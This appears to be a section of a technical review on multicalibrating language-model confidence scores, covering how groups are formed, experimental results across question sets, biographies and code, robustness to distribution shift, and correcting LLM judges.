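Other studies each measure calibration on one kind of task. On gaps in formal proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found an ECE of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, and more than 0.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested assistants that answer questions in several steps using tools. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated under ordinary conditions and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

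Measuring such differences is harder when a model doesn't reveal its probabilities. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) reports calibration by academic field for three smaller models that its researchers fine-tuned. Average ECE ranged from 0.097 in communication to 0.200 in management. The paper's calibration table omits the frontier reasoning models because their runs produced answers without token probabilities. A search in October 2026 found no calibration breakdown by subject or language for assistants newer than GPT-5.5, so a developer who builds on one would have to measure these differences herself.

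## What has happened when language models' confidence was multicalibrated?

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) tested ways of calibrating question-answering models over whole datasets. It suggested calibrating at a finer level, and noted that users may want different confidence thresholds in areas such as health and safety. Detommaso and colleagues used multicalibration to work at that finer level in 2024, and other researchers have since applied similar methods to biographies, code and answers with written reasoning. Correcting a model's confidence scores nearly always made them much more accurate, but ordinary calibration, which ignores groups, sometimes achieved most of the improvement.

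### How the experiments formed their groups

Researchers have to create the groups themselves, because questions to a language model don't come with attributes such as age or income. Detommaso and colleagues tried two ways to create them. In one, a program turned each question into a vector of numbers (an embedding), so that questions with similar meanings lay close together. A statistical model then divided the questions into clusters, using both the embeddings and the confidence scores.

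In the other method, a language model supplied the labels. StableBeluga2 generated 23 categories, including "algebra", "common misconceptions" and "cross-disciplinary questions", and a model then assigned each question its most likely categories. These labels are easier to understand than clusters, but the system has to run a model on every new question, and the model may mislabel it.

Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024), in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, also used embeddings, but divided them into regions so that each answer belongs to exactly one. Their method therefore gives group-wise calibration, but without the overlapping groups that multicalibration allows.

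Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, grouped biographies by facts about the person described, such as whether the person is a man or a woman. They took these facts from Wikidata, a public database, and defined each group by one fact or a pair of them. Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges (2025), in *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation*, grouped programming problems by complexity, prompt length, code length and programming language. Fedorova and colleagues combined clusters of similar questions with groups that depend on the model's written reasoning.

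| Study | Task | Models | Groups | How answers got their labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detommaso and colleagues | Six question sets | StableBeluga-13B, Flan-T5-base, Bloomz-7b1, Mistral-7B | Question clusters, or topics chosen by a model | Answer keys, with word overlap for one set |
| Manggala and colleagues | Five question sets | Mistral, Gemma | Separate regions of similar questions and answers | Llama 3.1 compared each answer with the known one |
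| Liu and Wu | Biographies of 8,541 people | Llama 2 7B Chat, Mistral 7B Instruct | 77 overlapping groups of people | A language model checked each claim |
| Campos and colleagues | Three programming benchmarks | Qwen3-Coder-30B, GPT-OSS-20B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Complexity, lengths, programming language | Checks of whether the code was correct |
| Fedorova and colleagues | Four question sets | Qwen3-8B | 27 to 42 topic clusters per set, ten properties of the reasoning | Answer keys |

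### Topic groups often added little to ordinary calibration

For their main results, Detommaso and colleagues asked each model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "True", relative to "False", as the starting score. They corrected the score using 80% of the labelled answers and tested it on the rest. One of their question sets was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with subjects from law to computer security.

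The table shows the average squared calibration error within some of MMLU's topics, averaged over the four models. "Improved patching" uses larger bins, linear corrections and early stopping. "Ordinary scaling" applies a single correction to the logit of every score and uses no groups. The last row is an unweighted average over all 16 topics.

| Topic | Uncorrected | Plain patching | Improved patching | Ordinary scaling |
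|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.126 | 0.042 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| Medicine | 0.062 | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| Mathematics | 0.159 | 0.056 | 0.023 | 0.025 |
| Security | 0.149 | 0.085 | 0.024 | 0.038 |
| Social sciences | 0.071 | 0.030 | 0.013 | 0.020 |
| Religion | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.064 | 0.068 |
| Miscellaneous | 0.026 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.032 |
| All 16 topics | 0.091 | 0.041 | 0.023 | 0.027 |

The square roots of these figures can be read roughly as percentage points. With improved patching, the error fell from about 36 points to 9 in law, but only from 30 to 25 in religion. Some of the remaining error in religion may be noise. If a topic has 35 test answers spread over ten confidence levels, and accuracy is 70% at every level, chance alone produces a squared error of about 10 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 35 = 0.06.

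Improved patching had a lower error than ordinary scaling in all 16 topics, but usually only slightly. On average, scaling reduced the error about 94% as much as improved patching did. Most of the original error was therefore general overconfidence or underconfidence, which one correction could fix for every topic. Regression with a separate term for each topic label gave almost the same results as scaling, so the labels added almost nothing there.

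The Brier scores show the same pattern. Scaling lowered the Brier score by 0.025 to 0.27 across the six question sets. With question clusters as groups, the better of improved patching and regression beat scaling by at most 0.0043 on any set. Plain patching overfitted and did worse than scaling on all six.

On MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, the groups made no difference. Scaling and improved patching both had an average Brier score of 0.1727, and forecasting "right" or "wrong" from either method's scores was 77.8% accurate. A score that gave every answer 22.2% confidence would always forecast "wrong", so it would have the same accuracy, and its Brier score would be 0.222 × 0.778 = 0.173. The corrected scores therefore contained hardly any information about which answers were right, either from the clusters or from the models' own judgement.

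Manggala and colleagues found a larger benefit from groups, but their measure favours their method because it tests the scores on the same regions of similar questions and answers that the method uses to correct them. The measure is the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across those regions. On MMLU, with two models and two ways of asking for confidence, the gap was 53 to 64 points before correction, 20 to 26 after ordinary scaling and 15 to 18 with the best group-wise method, which reduced the gap by 2 to 11 points more than scaling did. The regions don't correspond to named topics, so a user with a legal question couldn't tell from these results how well the scores work for law.

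The paper's most reliable method handles small regions by partly pooling data across regions. It fits a correction for each region but pulls it towards the overall pattern, so if a region has few labels, its correction depends more on data from the others. This could help an assistant with rare domains, as long as its errors there resemble its errors elsewhere.

Their guarantee also allows for errors in the judge's labels. If those errors make accuracy look up to ν higher or lower than it is, the permitted calibration error grows by ν. With 20,000 perfectly labelled answers, guaranteeing an error of at most 10 points in every combination of region and level takes about 500 labels in each. If the judge could be off by 10 points, no number of labels could bring the guaranteed error below 10 points.

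### Where groups made a larger difference

Liu and Wu's experiment with model-written biographies shows how badly an overall correction can serve particular groups. They split each biography into claims and scored every claim in three ways: by how often it appeared in other biographies the model wrote of the same person, by the model's "True" or "False" judgement, and by the model's rating of its confidence from 1 to 5. Using two models gave six combinations of model and scoring method.

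The table gives the range over the six combinations. The errors are square roots of the average squared calibration error, in percentage points.

| Method | Error over all claims | Error in the worst of 77 groups | Brier score over all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 13–57 | 26–66 | 0.177–0.475 |
| Ordinary scaling | 1.1–2.2 | 24–27 | 0.152–0.175 |
| Patching with groups | 1.4–2.3 | 11–13 | 0.148–0.164 |
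| Regression with groups | 1.1–1.5 | 7–9 | 0.143–0.161 |

After ordinary scaling, confidence differed from accuracy by at most about two points over all claims but by around 25 points in the worst group. For Llama's 1-to-5 ratings, scaling reduced the overall error from 13 points to 1 but left the worst group's error at 26, so a developer who looked only at the overall error would think the problem was solved.

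Regression had a lower error than patching in the worst group every time, although in theory it guarantees only multiaccuracy. This may be because it overfits less. Patching also worked much better here than in Detommaso and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because every biography supplies many labelled claims. But those claims aren't independent, because a model that knows little about a person will probably get several of them wrong.

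Liu and Wu also tested a guarantee for whole biographies. The system removes low-confidence claims until, with a chosen probability such as 90%, everything that remains is correct. Standard methods met these targets over all biographies, but their average miss across the groups was as large as 10 percentage points. Using group information reduced the misses, though not as much as it reduced calibration error.

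Campos and colleagues report large gains for code. They use a skill score, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting the overall success rate for every program. Multicalibration could raise this score by 1.03 compared with the raw confidence scores and by 0.37 compared with ordinary calibration. Since a skill score can't exceed 1, the raw scores behind the first figure must have been worse than predicting the overall success rate every time. If half the programs are correct, a gain of 0.37 lowers the Brier score by about 0.09, which is about 20 times the largest gain over scaling in Detommaso and colleagues' main results.

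Multicalibration probably helps with programming tasks because their difficulty varies so much. Campos and colleagues contrast sorting a list with implementing a scheme that computes on encrypted data. One of their benchmarks also covers 20 programming languages and another covers 40, and a model may write code far better in common languages than in rare ones.

Fedorova and colleagues found a similarly uneven case in PopQA, a set of short factual questions. Qwen3-8B answered only 21% of them correctly. With ordinary histogram binning, its confidence was about 66 points off on the worst topic. Adding topic groups reduced this error to 30 points.

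A developer can estimate in advance whether grouping by topic is worth the effort. If a score gives every answer the same confidence, replacing it with each topic's accuracy lowers the Brier score by the variance of accuracy between topics. If topics typically differ from the overall accuracy by 5 percentage points, the reduction is 0.05² = 0.0025. If they differ by 20 points, the reduction is 0.04. A score that varies from answer to answer may already capture some of these differences, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

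### Groups from the model's written reasoning

Grouping questions by topic can't reveal errors that cancel out within every topic. Fedorova and colleagues therefore looked at the reasoning that Qwen3-8B wrote before each answer. They had a larger model, Gemma4-31B, answer ten yes-or-no questions about each piece of reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, seriously considered two answers, corrected an earlier claim or checked a step in another way. They gave Gemma4-31B only the reasoning, not the answer key or the confidence score.

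These properties were common enough to be useful. The reasoning expressed uncertainty explicitly in 53% of the 14,609 test answers and certainty in only 3%. In 47%, the reasoning contained unresolved doubts but ended with an unqualified answer, so a user who saw only that answer would have no sign of them.

The table gives Brier scores on new answers. The second row shows the Brier score from giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's overall accuracy. "Topics and reasoning" uses both kinds of group, and the last row compares it with using topics alone.

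| Score | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Constant | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.166 |
| Histogram binning, no groups | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |
| Reduction from adding reasoning | 11.3% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 4.5% |

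The uncorrected scores were worse than a constant score on all four sets. On MMLU and its harder version, MMLU-Pro, even the score corrected by histogram binning was barely better than a constant, so the starting score gave users almost no help in choosing which answers to check. Most of the useful information came from the groups. On every set except PopQA, the reasoning groups alone did better than the topic groups alone.

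The computer-security answers described earlier show what the reasoning groups add. Where the reasoning had weighed several plausible answers, 17 of 34 answers were right (50.0%), compared with 48 of 53 elsewhere (90.6%). This difference of about four standard errors is unlikely to be chance if it was a single comparison chosen beforehand, but it is weaker evidence if it was one of the most striking among 39 topics, ten reasoning questions and several confidence levels. The lower Brier scores on all four question sets are stronger evidence that reasoning groups help, because they don't depend on one example.

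Correcting confidence using groups based only on the model's reasoning also improved calibration within topics. On MMLU, the squared error in the worst topic was 0.061 after binning without groups, 0.031 with topic groups and 0.029 with reasoning groups. This seems to be because doubtful reasoning signals the same kind of error in many subjects. In all six MMLU topics that Fedorova and colleagues display, when the original confidence was 90–100%, the binned score was too high if the reasoning expressed uncertainty and too low if it didn't. But on PopQA, the squared error in the worst topic was 0.192 with reasoning groups, compared with 0.090 with topic groups. A developer who needs good calibration in particular topics therefore still has to list them.

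The quality of the labels mattered. With both kinds of group, the Brier score on MMLU was 0.112 when Gemma4-31B labelled Qwen3-8B's reasoning and 0.121 when Qwen3-8B labelled its own. With labels from the smaller Qwen3-4B it was 0.124, not far below the 0.127 from topics alone. Part of the gain with Gemma4-31B may come from the larger model recognising mistakes in the reasoning, in which case its labels would be more a second opinion than a neutral description. A developer may not have a stronger model to label her best assistant's reasoning.

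Fedorova and colleagues also formed groups from simple text features, which need no labelling model. They used the length of the reasoning and how often it contained hedging phrases, contrasts such as "however", and tentative phrases such as "I think". Adding these groups to the topic groups gave roughly 60% of the improvement that Gemma's labels gave on three of the four question sets, but only about 20% on PopQA.

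The same approach helped less when the task was to predict whether a response was unsafe. Using human safety labels for 15,461 examples, Fedorova and colleagues found that the ten reasoning questions lowered the Brier score only from 0.107 to 0.106. Five more questions, written specifically about safety, lowered it to 0.102. But the squared error in the worst topic rose from 0.068 with topics alone to 0.106 with all fifteen questions. These figures are uncertain enough that the rise may be chance, but they show why a developer should check the worst topic as well as the average.

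### Groups that matter to users and groups that reveal errors

Fedorova and colleagues distinguish two reasons for putting a group on the list. One is that the group is externally important, meaning that its calibration matters for reasons outside the prediction problem. Medicine is an example, because a patient may act on a wrong answer, so calibration there would matter even if listing medicine did not improve the average Brier score.

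A set of groups is internally important if it reveals errors that the externally important groups miss. For example, the group of answers whose reasoning contains a correction is worth including because it improves other predictions, even if nobody cares about calibration on that group for its own sake.

Their exact definition refers to the patching algorithm. Suppose it first runs with only the externally important groups. The extra groups are internally important if at least one of these holds:

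- at some step, one of the extra groups offers a more valuable patch than any externally important group
- when the algorithm has finished, the score is still miscalibrated on the extra groups

If neither holds, adding the groups doesn't change which patches the algorithm makes, their order, or when it stops, apart from ties. Internal importance is therefore necessary for the extra groups to lower the Brier score.

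It is not sufficient, because the algorithm always makes the most valuable patch available, which can be the wrong choice. Fedorova and colleagues give an example with three equally common kinds of case, which here are kinds of question to an assistant. The original list contains one group, made up of kinds A and B, and the developer adds the group of all questions.

| Kind of question | Accuracy | Starting score | Final score, original list | Final score, longer list |
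|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 20% | 100% | 80% |
| B | 0% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| C | 60% | 20% | 20% | 80% |

With the original list, the algorithm corrects A and B separately, because they start with different scores. With the longer list, it first corrects A and C together. Both start at 20%, and their average accuracy is 80%, so this patch lowers the Brier score by ⅔ × 0.6² = 0.24, more than the 0.21 from correcting A or B alone. But A now has the same score as B, and no group on the list separates them, so with the example's loose tolerance the algorithm stops there.

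A stricter tolerance doesn't solve the problem. The algorithm would continue until it assigned 50% to A and B and 60% to C. Those scores are perfectly multicalibrated on both groups but don't distinguish A from B, and their Brier score would be about 0.25, compared with 0.13 for the original list. A developer can avoid this by also listing the starting score's own confidence levels as groups, as Hébert-Johnson and colleagues do. With a strict tolerance as well, the algorithm would separate B again and reach the true accuracy of all three kinds.

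The developer needs to test extra groups on labelled answers that weren't used in the correction. If the groups don't lower the Brier score on those answers, or if they make results worse in an important domain, the developer can remove them. Groups that matter for reasons outside the test should stay on the list regardless of the result.

### Who chooses the domains, and what a missing group hides

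In these experiments, researchers and algorithms chose the groups. That is reasonable for internally important groups, since researchers can test on data whether they help, but less suitable for externally important ones. An algorithm can cluster questions about drug doses without measuring how much harm a wrong dose does. Doctors, lawyers and the people who rely on the answers can better judge which domains need accurate confidence.

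Automatic methods also tend to favour common subjects. Liu and Wu chose attributes that many people in their dataset share. Fedorova and colleagues checked topic calibration only for clusters with at least 1% of the calibration answers, which excluded three of the 37 PopQA clusters. Such limits make statistical sense because small groups give noisy results, but they can also remove a rare and dangerous kind of question from the evaluation without anyone deciding that it doesn't matter.

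A cluster's name also may not match its contents. Fedorova and colleagues named their clusters by looking at characteristic words and typical questions. On MMLU, the names fitted quite well. The chemistry cluster contained 62 of 63 high-school chemistry questions and 28 of 31 college ones. But some clusters combined related subjects, and 38% of questions belonged to more than one cluster. A claim that confidence is calibrated "in chemistry" would be about the cluster, so a developer should check it against questions that people have sorted by subject.

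Detommaso and colleagues did a check of this kind. They corrected scores using topics that a model had assigned but measured errors in MMLU's own topics, so labelling mistakes could show up in the results. A developer could go further and leave some groups out of the correction. If confidence is also accurate in those groups, this is some evidence that the correction works beyond the groups it used.

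A reported worst-group error covers only the groups someone listed. Liu and Wu's 77 groups include pairs of attributes but not combinations of three. A score could have low error on all 77 groups and still be far off for, say, female politicians from a particular country. Adding that combination to the list would reveal the error if enough labelled biographies existed.

Sometimes adding a group wouldn't help, because the dataset contains no examples of it. Liu and Wu started with a set of Google search questions, collected the people named in the short answers or the accompanying Wikipedia articles, and kept those with a matching Wikidata entry. People without an entry are likely to be more obscure, and models may know less about them. Correcting or evaluating confidence on this dataset can't show how reliable the models' biographies of these people are. Similarly, an assistant's calibration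 set can't show how reliable the assistant is on the kinds of questions it leaves out, so choosing the domains has to start before anyone collects the labelled answers.

### How far the results carry over to a deployed assistant

The experiments used open models that are small by current standards. The largest, in the programming study, had 32 billion parameters, and most had 13 billion or fewer. The correction methods would work with any model, because they require only scores, group labels and judgements of whether the answers were correct, but the size of the improvement is much less likely to carry over to other models.

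Many of the raw confidence scores were very poor, so almost any correction would have looked impressive. On MMLU, the raw scores in Detommaso and colleagues' experiment had a Brier score of 0.305, worse than giving every answer 50% confidence. Recent assistants start out better calibrated, with overall calibration errors of 7 to 9 points for two of them on ConfidenceBench. Comparing multicalibration with ordinary calibration is therefore more relevant than comparing it with raw scores.

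Higher accuracy also makes miscalibration within groups harder to detect. If an assistant gets 97% of the answers in a domain right, 1,000 labelled answers contain only about 30 mistakes. Split among ten properties of the reasoning and several confidence levels, those mistakes leave very few in each combination. Reasoning groups helped models that got 62% or 83% of questions right, but for a model that rarely fails, the benefit may be smaller or may require a much larger calibration set.

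Most benchmark questions have one correct answer that a program can check against a key. Users also ask for advice, summaries and plans, which may be partly right and which judges may disagree about. The biographies are the closest to these, but they consist of factual claims about public figures. Exact matching can also mark a correct answer wrong if its wording isn't in the key, which makes the model look less accurate than it is.

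A company that builds on another company's assistant may not have access to some of the information these methods used. Several experiments took their starting scores from token probabilities, and Fedorova and colleagues needed the full written reasoning. Manggala and colleagues' approach is easier to apply without this access, because it can start from the confidence a model states in words.

The method of comparison carries over best. A developer can collect labelled answers to her own users' questions, correct one copy of the confidence score with ordinary scaling and another by group, and compare their Brier scores and worst-domain errors on new answers. In the question-answering experiments, correcting by group sometimes gave almost no improvement over scaling. With biographies, scaling alone would have left a 25-point error in one of the groups.

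## Does the guarantee survive a change in users, questions or model?

Every method that uses a calibration set to correct a score assumes that future questions and answers will come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Detommaso and colleagues define a score as multicalibrated only with respect to a particular data distribution. An assistant's distribution soon changes, for example when a hospital buys access for its staff or the developer releases a new version of the model.

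Group-wise calibration survives some of these changes, such as a change in the mix of topics in this example. In the capitals-and-citations example, half the questions were about each topic, and the assistant got 96% of the capitals and 64% of the citations right. Suppose the mix changes to 10% capitals and 90% citations. Overall accuracy falls to 0.1 × 96% + 0.9 × 64% = 67.2%, so the flat 80% score, which used to be perfectly calibrated, is now 12.8 points too high. The separate scores of 96% for capitals and 64% for citations are still right, and their average over the new mix falls to 67.2% without any new labels.

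### Covariate shift and label shift

That example is a covariate shift, which *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) defines as a change in the mix of cases while the probability of each outcome for a given case stays the same. In a label shift, the share of each outcome changes, but the mix of cases within each outcome doesn't.

A label shift would make both topic scores wrong. Originally, capitals made up 60% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. If overall accuracy drops to 60% and those two shares stay fixed, capitals become 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 40% of the questions. The assistant is then right on 90% of the capitals and 40% of the citations.

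When new people start using an unchanged assistant, covariate shift is usually the more plausible assumption, because the same question should get an equally reliable answer whoever asks it.

### Why one score can serve many mixes

Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, prove a general version of this result. Call the labelled cases the source and the new ones the target. Each case x has a weight w(x), its frequency in the target divided by its frequency in the source. In the example, the weight is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for capitals and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for citations. Under covariate shift, the average error in the target is a weighted average of the errors in the source:

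E_target[y − f(x)] = E_source[w(x) · (y − f(x))]

For the flat 80% score, this is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.16 − 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.16 = −0.128, the 12.8 points found above.

The right-hand side has the same form as multiaccuracy, with weights in place of yes-or-no groups. If a score keeps that average within α of zero for every function on a list, and w is on the list, then mean confidence on the target data is within α of accuracy. The developer doesn't need to know in advance which shift will happen. If w isn't on the list, the error is at most α plus the average difference between w and the closest function on the list.

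Kim and colleagues call a score universally adaptable if it does nearly as well on any target as propensity score reweighting. That older method reweights the labelled source data to resemble the target and needs a new model of the shift for every target. Multiaccuracy is enough for universal adaptability, which concerns only the overall average. Multicalibration is needed for the score to stay calibrated at each confidence level in the target, because the weighted errors must then average to zero at each level in the source.

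A list of groups also covers weights made by adding multiples of those groups, such as 0.2 for capitals plus 1.8 for citations. The earlier example in which the assistant gave every answer 70% confidence shows which shifts this leaves out. The listed groups there were medicine, recent events and all questions.

| Kind of question | Accuracy | Original mix | More medicine and more recent events | More recent medical questions only |
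|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent medical | 50% | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| Older medical | 90% | 25% | 30% | 16.7% |
| Other recent | 90% | 25% | 20% | 16.7% |
| Neither | 50% | 25% | 10% | 16.7% |
| Overall accuracy | | 70% | 70% | 63.3% |

In the fourth column, each question has a weight of 0.4, plus 0.8 if it is about medicine and 0.4 if it is about recent events, so the flat score stays right overall. The weights in the last column can't be written as a sum of this kind, and the score is 6.7 points too high.

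Even in the fourth column, accuracy within medicine falls from 70% to 67.1%. A score stays calibrated inside its groups after a shift only if the list also contains each group multiplied by the weights. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) takes this condition from earlier work.

Rare domains are especially risky. If a domain grows from 1% of the traffic to 50%, its weight is 50. A guarantee that multiplies each group's error by its share of the original traffic may allow an error of any size in such a domain, and after the shift that error affects half of all answers.

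A developer can estimate the weights without labelling any new answers. She trains a classifier to tell new questions from old ones, and *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives the formula for converting its output into weights. With equally many old and new questions, a question to which the classifier assigns a 90% probability of being new has a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9. If large weights cluster on a combination that isn't on her list, she should add it and label some answers there before relying on the old scores.

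### Tests on health and voting surveys

Kim and colleagues tested their result on two US health surveys linked to death records. They trained a random forest (a large set of decision trees) on about 20,000 adults in the first survey to predict death within 15 years, then used it to estimate death rates in the second. The first survey had a larger share of older people, and 27.7% of its participants died, compared with 17.6% in the second. The table shows how many percentage points some of the estimates were from the true rate.

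| Group in the second survey | True rate | Rate in the first survey | Reweighting | Random forest | Multicalibrated forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17.6% | 10.1 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| White | 18.7% | 18.6 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Hispanic | 10.2% | 8.2 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Aged 18–24 | 2.2% | 1.6 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| Aged 75 and over | 86.3% | 4.2 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2.2 |

Multicalibration reduced the forest's error in 11 of the 12 groups they report. The exception was people aged 75 and over.

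The row for white respondents matters most for an assistant. Their death rate was 37.3% in one survey and 18.7% in the other, so using the group's average from one survey to predict deaths in the other would have been badly wrong. The forest did better because it also used age, health and smoking. Similarly, if doctors replace students as the main users, the medical questions may get harder, which would lower accuracy in medicine even if the assistant were as reliable as before on each question. The domain's old average would then be too high, but a confidence score that also tracks difficulty could still be right.

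In their other experiment, they used polls on whether people had voted in 2014 and artificially widened the difference between an online sample and a higher-quality one. A score corrected with linear functions stayed accurate even under extreme shifts. One corrected with decision trees did well when a tree had generated the shift, but had considerable errors when the shift followed a smooth logistic formula. The protection therefore depends on whether the groups suit the shift that occurs.

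### Estimating accuracy among new users

A developer may want to know how often an assistant is right for a new set of users without checking their answers. This is prevalence estimation, or estimating how common something is from an imperfect measurement. The standard method measures a classifier's error rates on labelled data, then uses them to correct the classifier's count on the new data. *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs* (Linder, Leeper and colleagues, 2026) shows that this method fails under covariate shift because the error rates change.

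A crude classifier might label every capital correct and every citation incorrect. In the original mix, it would label 60% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones correct. If it labels a share s of answers correct, the standard estimate of accuracy is (s − 0.10)/(0.60 − 0.10). The table compares this estimate with the average of the topic scores.

| | Original mix | Covariate shift to 90% citations | Label shift to 60% accuracy |
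|---|---|---|---|
| Share counted as right | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Standard estimate | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Average of the topic scores | 80% | 67.2% | 76.8% |
| True accuracy | 80% | 67.2% | 60% |

Each method is exactly right under one kind of shift and wrong under the other. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) likewise offers two ways of extending an estimate to new data, each with a different assumption about what stays stable. Users have to choose between them based on what they know about the situation, because they can't always tell from unlabelled data alone which assumption holds.

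In Linder and colleagues' simulation of covariate shift, the bias of standard methods grew with the size of the shift, while the multicalibrated estimate stayed close to the truth. Multicalibration also substantially reduced bias when they estimated employment rates across US states and when they used a language model to classify political texts from four countries. They warn that the calibration data should cover the main ways the target populations may differ. For an assistant that will be used in several countries, this means labelling answers in each language, even those with few current users.

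### When accuracy changes within a domain

None of these results helps if the assistant's reliability on the same kind of question changes. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) simulated changes in how common an outcome was within groups. The gap in bias between groups grew for every method, including ordinary training, because the scores still reflected the old rates.

A new model version can have this effect in every domain at once, even if it is better. If the developer adds a literature search and accuracy on citations rises from 64% to 90%, the old score is 26 points too low and users waste time checking good references. A hundred new labels would be enough to detect that change, but they would often miss a change of five points because the standard error of the accuracy estimate is about 4.8 points. Updating the program that assigns questions to domains can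 also make the scores inaccurate, since "medicine" may then contain different questions. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) recommends continued checks against human judgement because model updates and changes in content can alter a language model's behaviour.

Misleading prompts are harder to plan for. Someone who wants to make the assistant look reliable when it isn't can find questions it answers wrongly with high confidence and ask only those. This may still formally be a covariate shift, but its weights depend on where the score is wrong, which a list of ordinary domains can't express. A prompt can also contain invented evidence unlike anything in the calibration set, in which case there are no similar labelled answers to reweight.

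Wu and colleagues try to extend the guarantee to changes in accuracy itself. They let groups depend on the outcome as well as the case, which is possible during correction because the outcomes are known. Some lists of such groups are impossible to satisfy. If "all answers" and "correct answers" are both groups, every correct answer must get 100% confidence, and every wrong answer must then get 0% for confidence to be calibrated over all answers.

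Their practical method uses labelled data from several settings, or looks for hidden subgroups in a single dataset. It searches for a score whose levels mean the same thing in every setting. This can require ignoring a feature that predicts well in only some of them. For an assistant, that feature might be the length of its written reasoning, if long reasoning signals doubt in one model version but not in the next. Ignoring it makes the score less accurate for the first version.

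They tested the method on numerical predictions about new data, choosing settings using only the original data. For personal income, the typical error fell from 0.487 with ordinary training to 0.428, while training on the new data itself gave 0.332. For a ship's power consumption, the errors were 1.92, 1.61 and 1.18, with standard errors of about 0.2 for the first two. On a third task, estimating poverty from satellite images, the improvement was far smaller than the standard error. At best, the method achieved about 40% of the improvement that came from training on the new data. None of these tests applied it to an assistant's confidence.

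### Moving a corrected score to another benchmark

Fedorova and colleagues tested how well confidence corrections for Qwen3-8B carry over to new questions. They fitted each correction on one of their four question sets, froze it and tested it on the other three. The model and the original confidence score stayed the same. The table gives Brier scores for five of the twelve combinations. The last column gives the scores after calibrating on the tested set itself, with both kinds of group.

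| Calibrated on | Tested on | Uncorrected | Topic groups | Reasoning groups | Both | Both, calibrated on tested set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | MMLU-Pro | 0.359 | 0.171 | 0.147 | 0.147 | 0.139 |
| TriviaQA | MMLU | 0.233 | 0.185 | 0.128 | 0.130 | 0.112 |
| MMLU | TriviaQA | 0.294 | 0.272 | 0.184 | 0.190 | 0.163 |
| PopQA | MMLU | 0.233 | 0.432 | 0.240 | 0.269 | 0.112 |
| MMLU | PopQA | 0.382 | 0.468 | 0.245 | 0.259 | 0.109 |

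Corrections transferred between MMLU and its harder version with little loss. Between MMLU and PopQA, corrections based on topic groups made the confidence scores worse than no correction at all. Qwen3-8B gets 83% of MMLU questions right and 21% of PopQA questions, so a correction learned on one sets confidence far too high or too low on the other. The topics also differ, so the system has to assign a question about an obscure film to whichever MMLU topics seem closest.

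Reasoning groups transferred better than topic groups in all twelve combinations, probably because a group such as "the reasoning weighs two plausible answers" means much the same in any subject. Adding topic groups to the reasoning groups made the transferred score slightly worse in eleven of the twelve.

With both kinds of group, the transferred score beat the uncorrected one in eleven of the twelve combinations, but the uncorrected scores were poor. A constant score equal to the model's accuracy on the new set would have beaten the transferred score in five combinations, all involving PopQA. A developer could estimate that constant from about a hundred labelled answers, and so should collect at least that many before reusing an old correction on unfamiliar questions.

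### Labels that are wrong or come from another model

Fedorova and colleagues suggest that a developer without labels might use a stronger language model as a judge, but advise caution. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) works through a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. If true accuracy is θ, the share it accepts is

0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ) = 0.3 + 0.6θ

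The judge's estimate of accuracy is too high when true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above. In the capitals-and-citations example, the judge would estimate accuracy at 87.6% for capitals and 68.4% for citations, shrinking the real 32-point difference to 19 points. A score multicalibrated on the judge's labels would pass every check that uses the same judge, despite these errors.

With some true labels, a developer can measure the judge's error rates and reverse the formula, subtracting 0.3 and dividing by 0.6. The division magnifies random error, so the same precision requires almost three times as many judged answers. The correction also needs the right error rates for each domain. Suppose the judge is poor at recognising invented citations and rejects only 40% of the wrong ones. It then accepts 79.2% of all citations, and the correction based on its usual error rates gives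 82%, even further from the true 64%.

Multicalibration can also correct the judge. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) studies judges that choose the better of two answers, and treats their biases as errors within groups. If a judge favours longer answers, for example, its confidence will be too high when it picks the longer one, and a correction for that group can lower it. On five benchmark datasets, the method reduced known biases and made the judge more accurate. The paper uses human preference as the standard, so a corrected judge may still choose a persuasive wrong answer if people do.

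### Correcting the score continuously

The online methods described earlier do not assume a fixed distribution. Fedorova and colleagues suggest them for cases where no calibration set exists and answers accumulate as people use the assistant.

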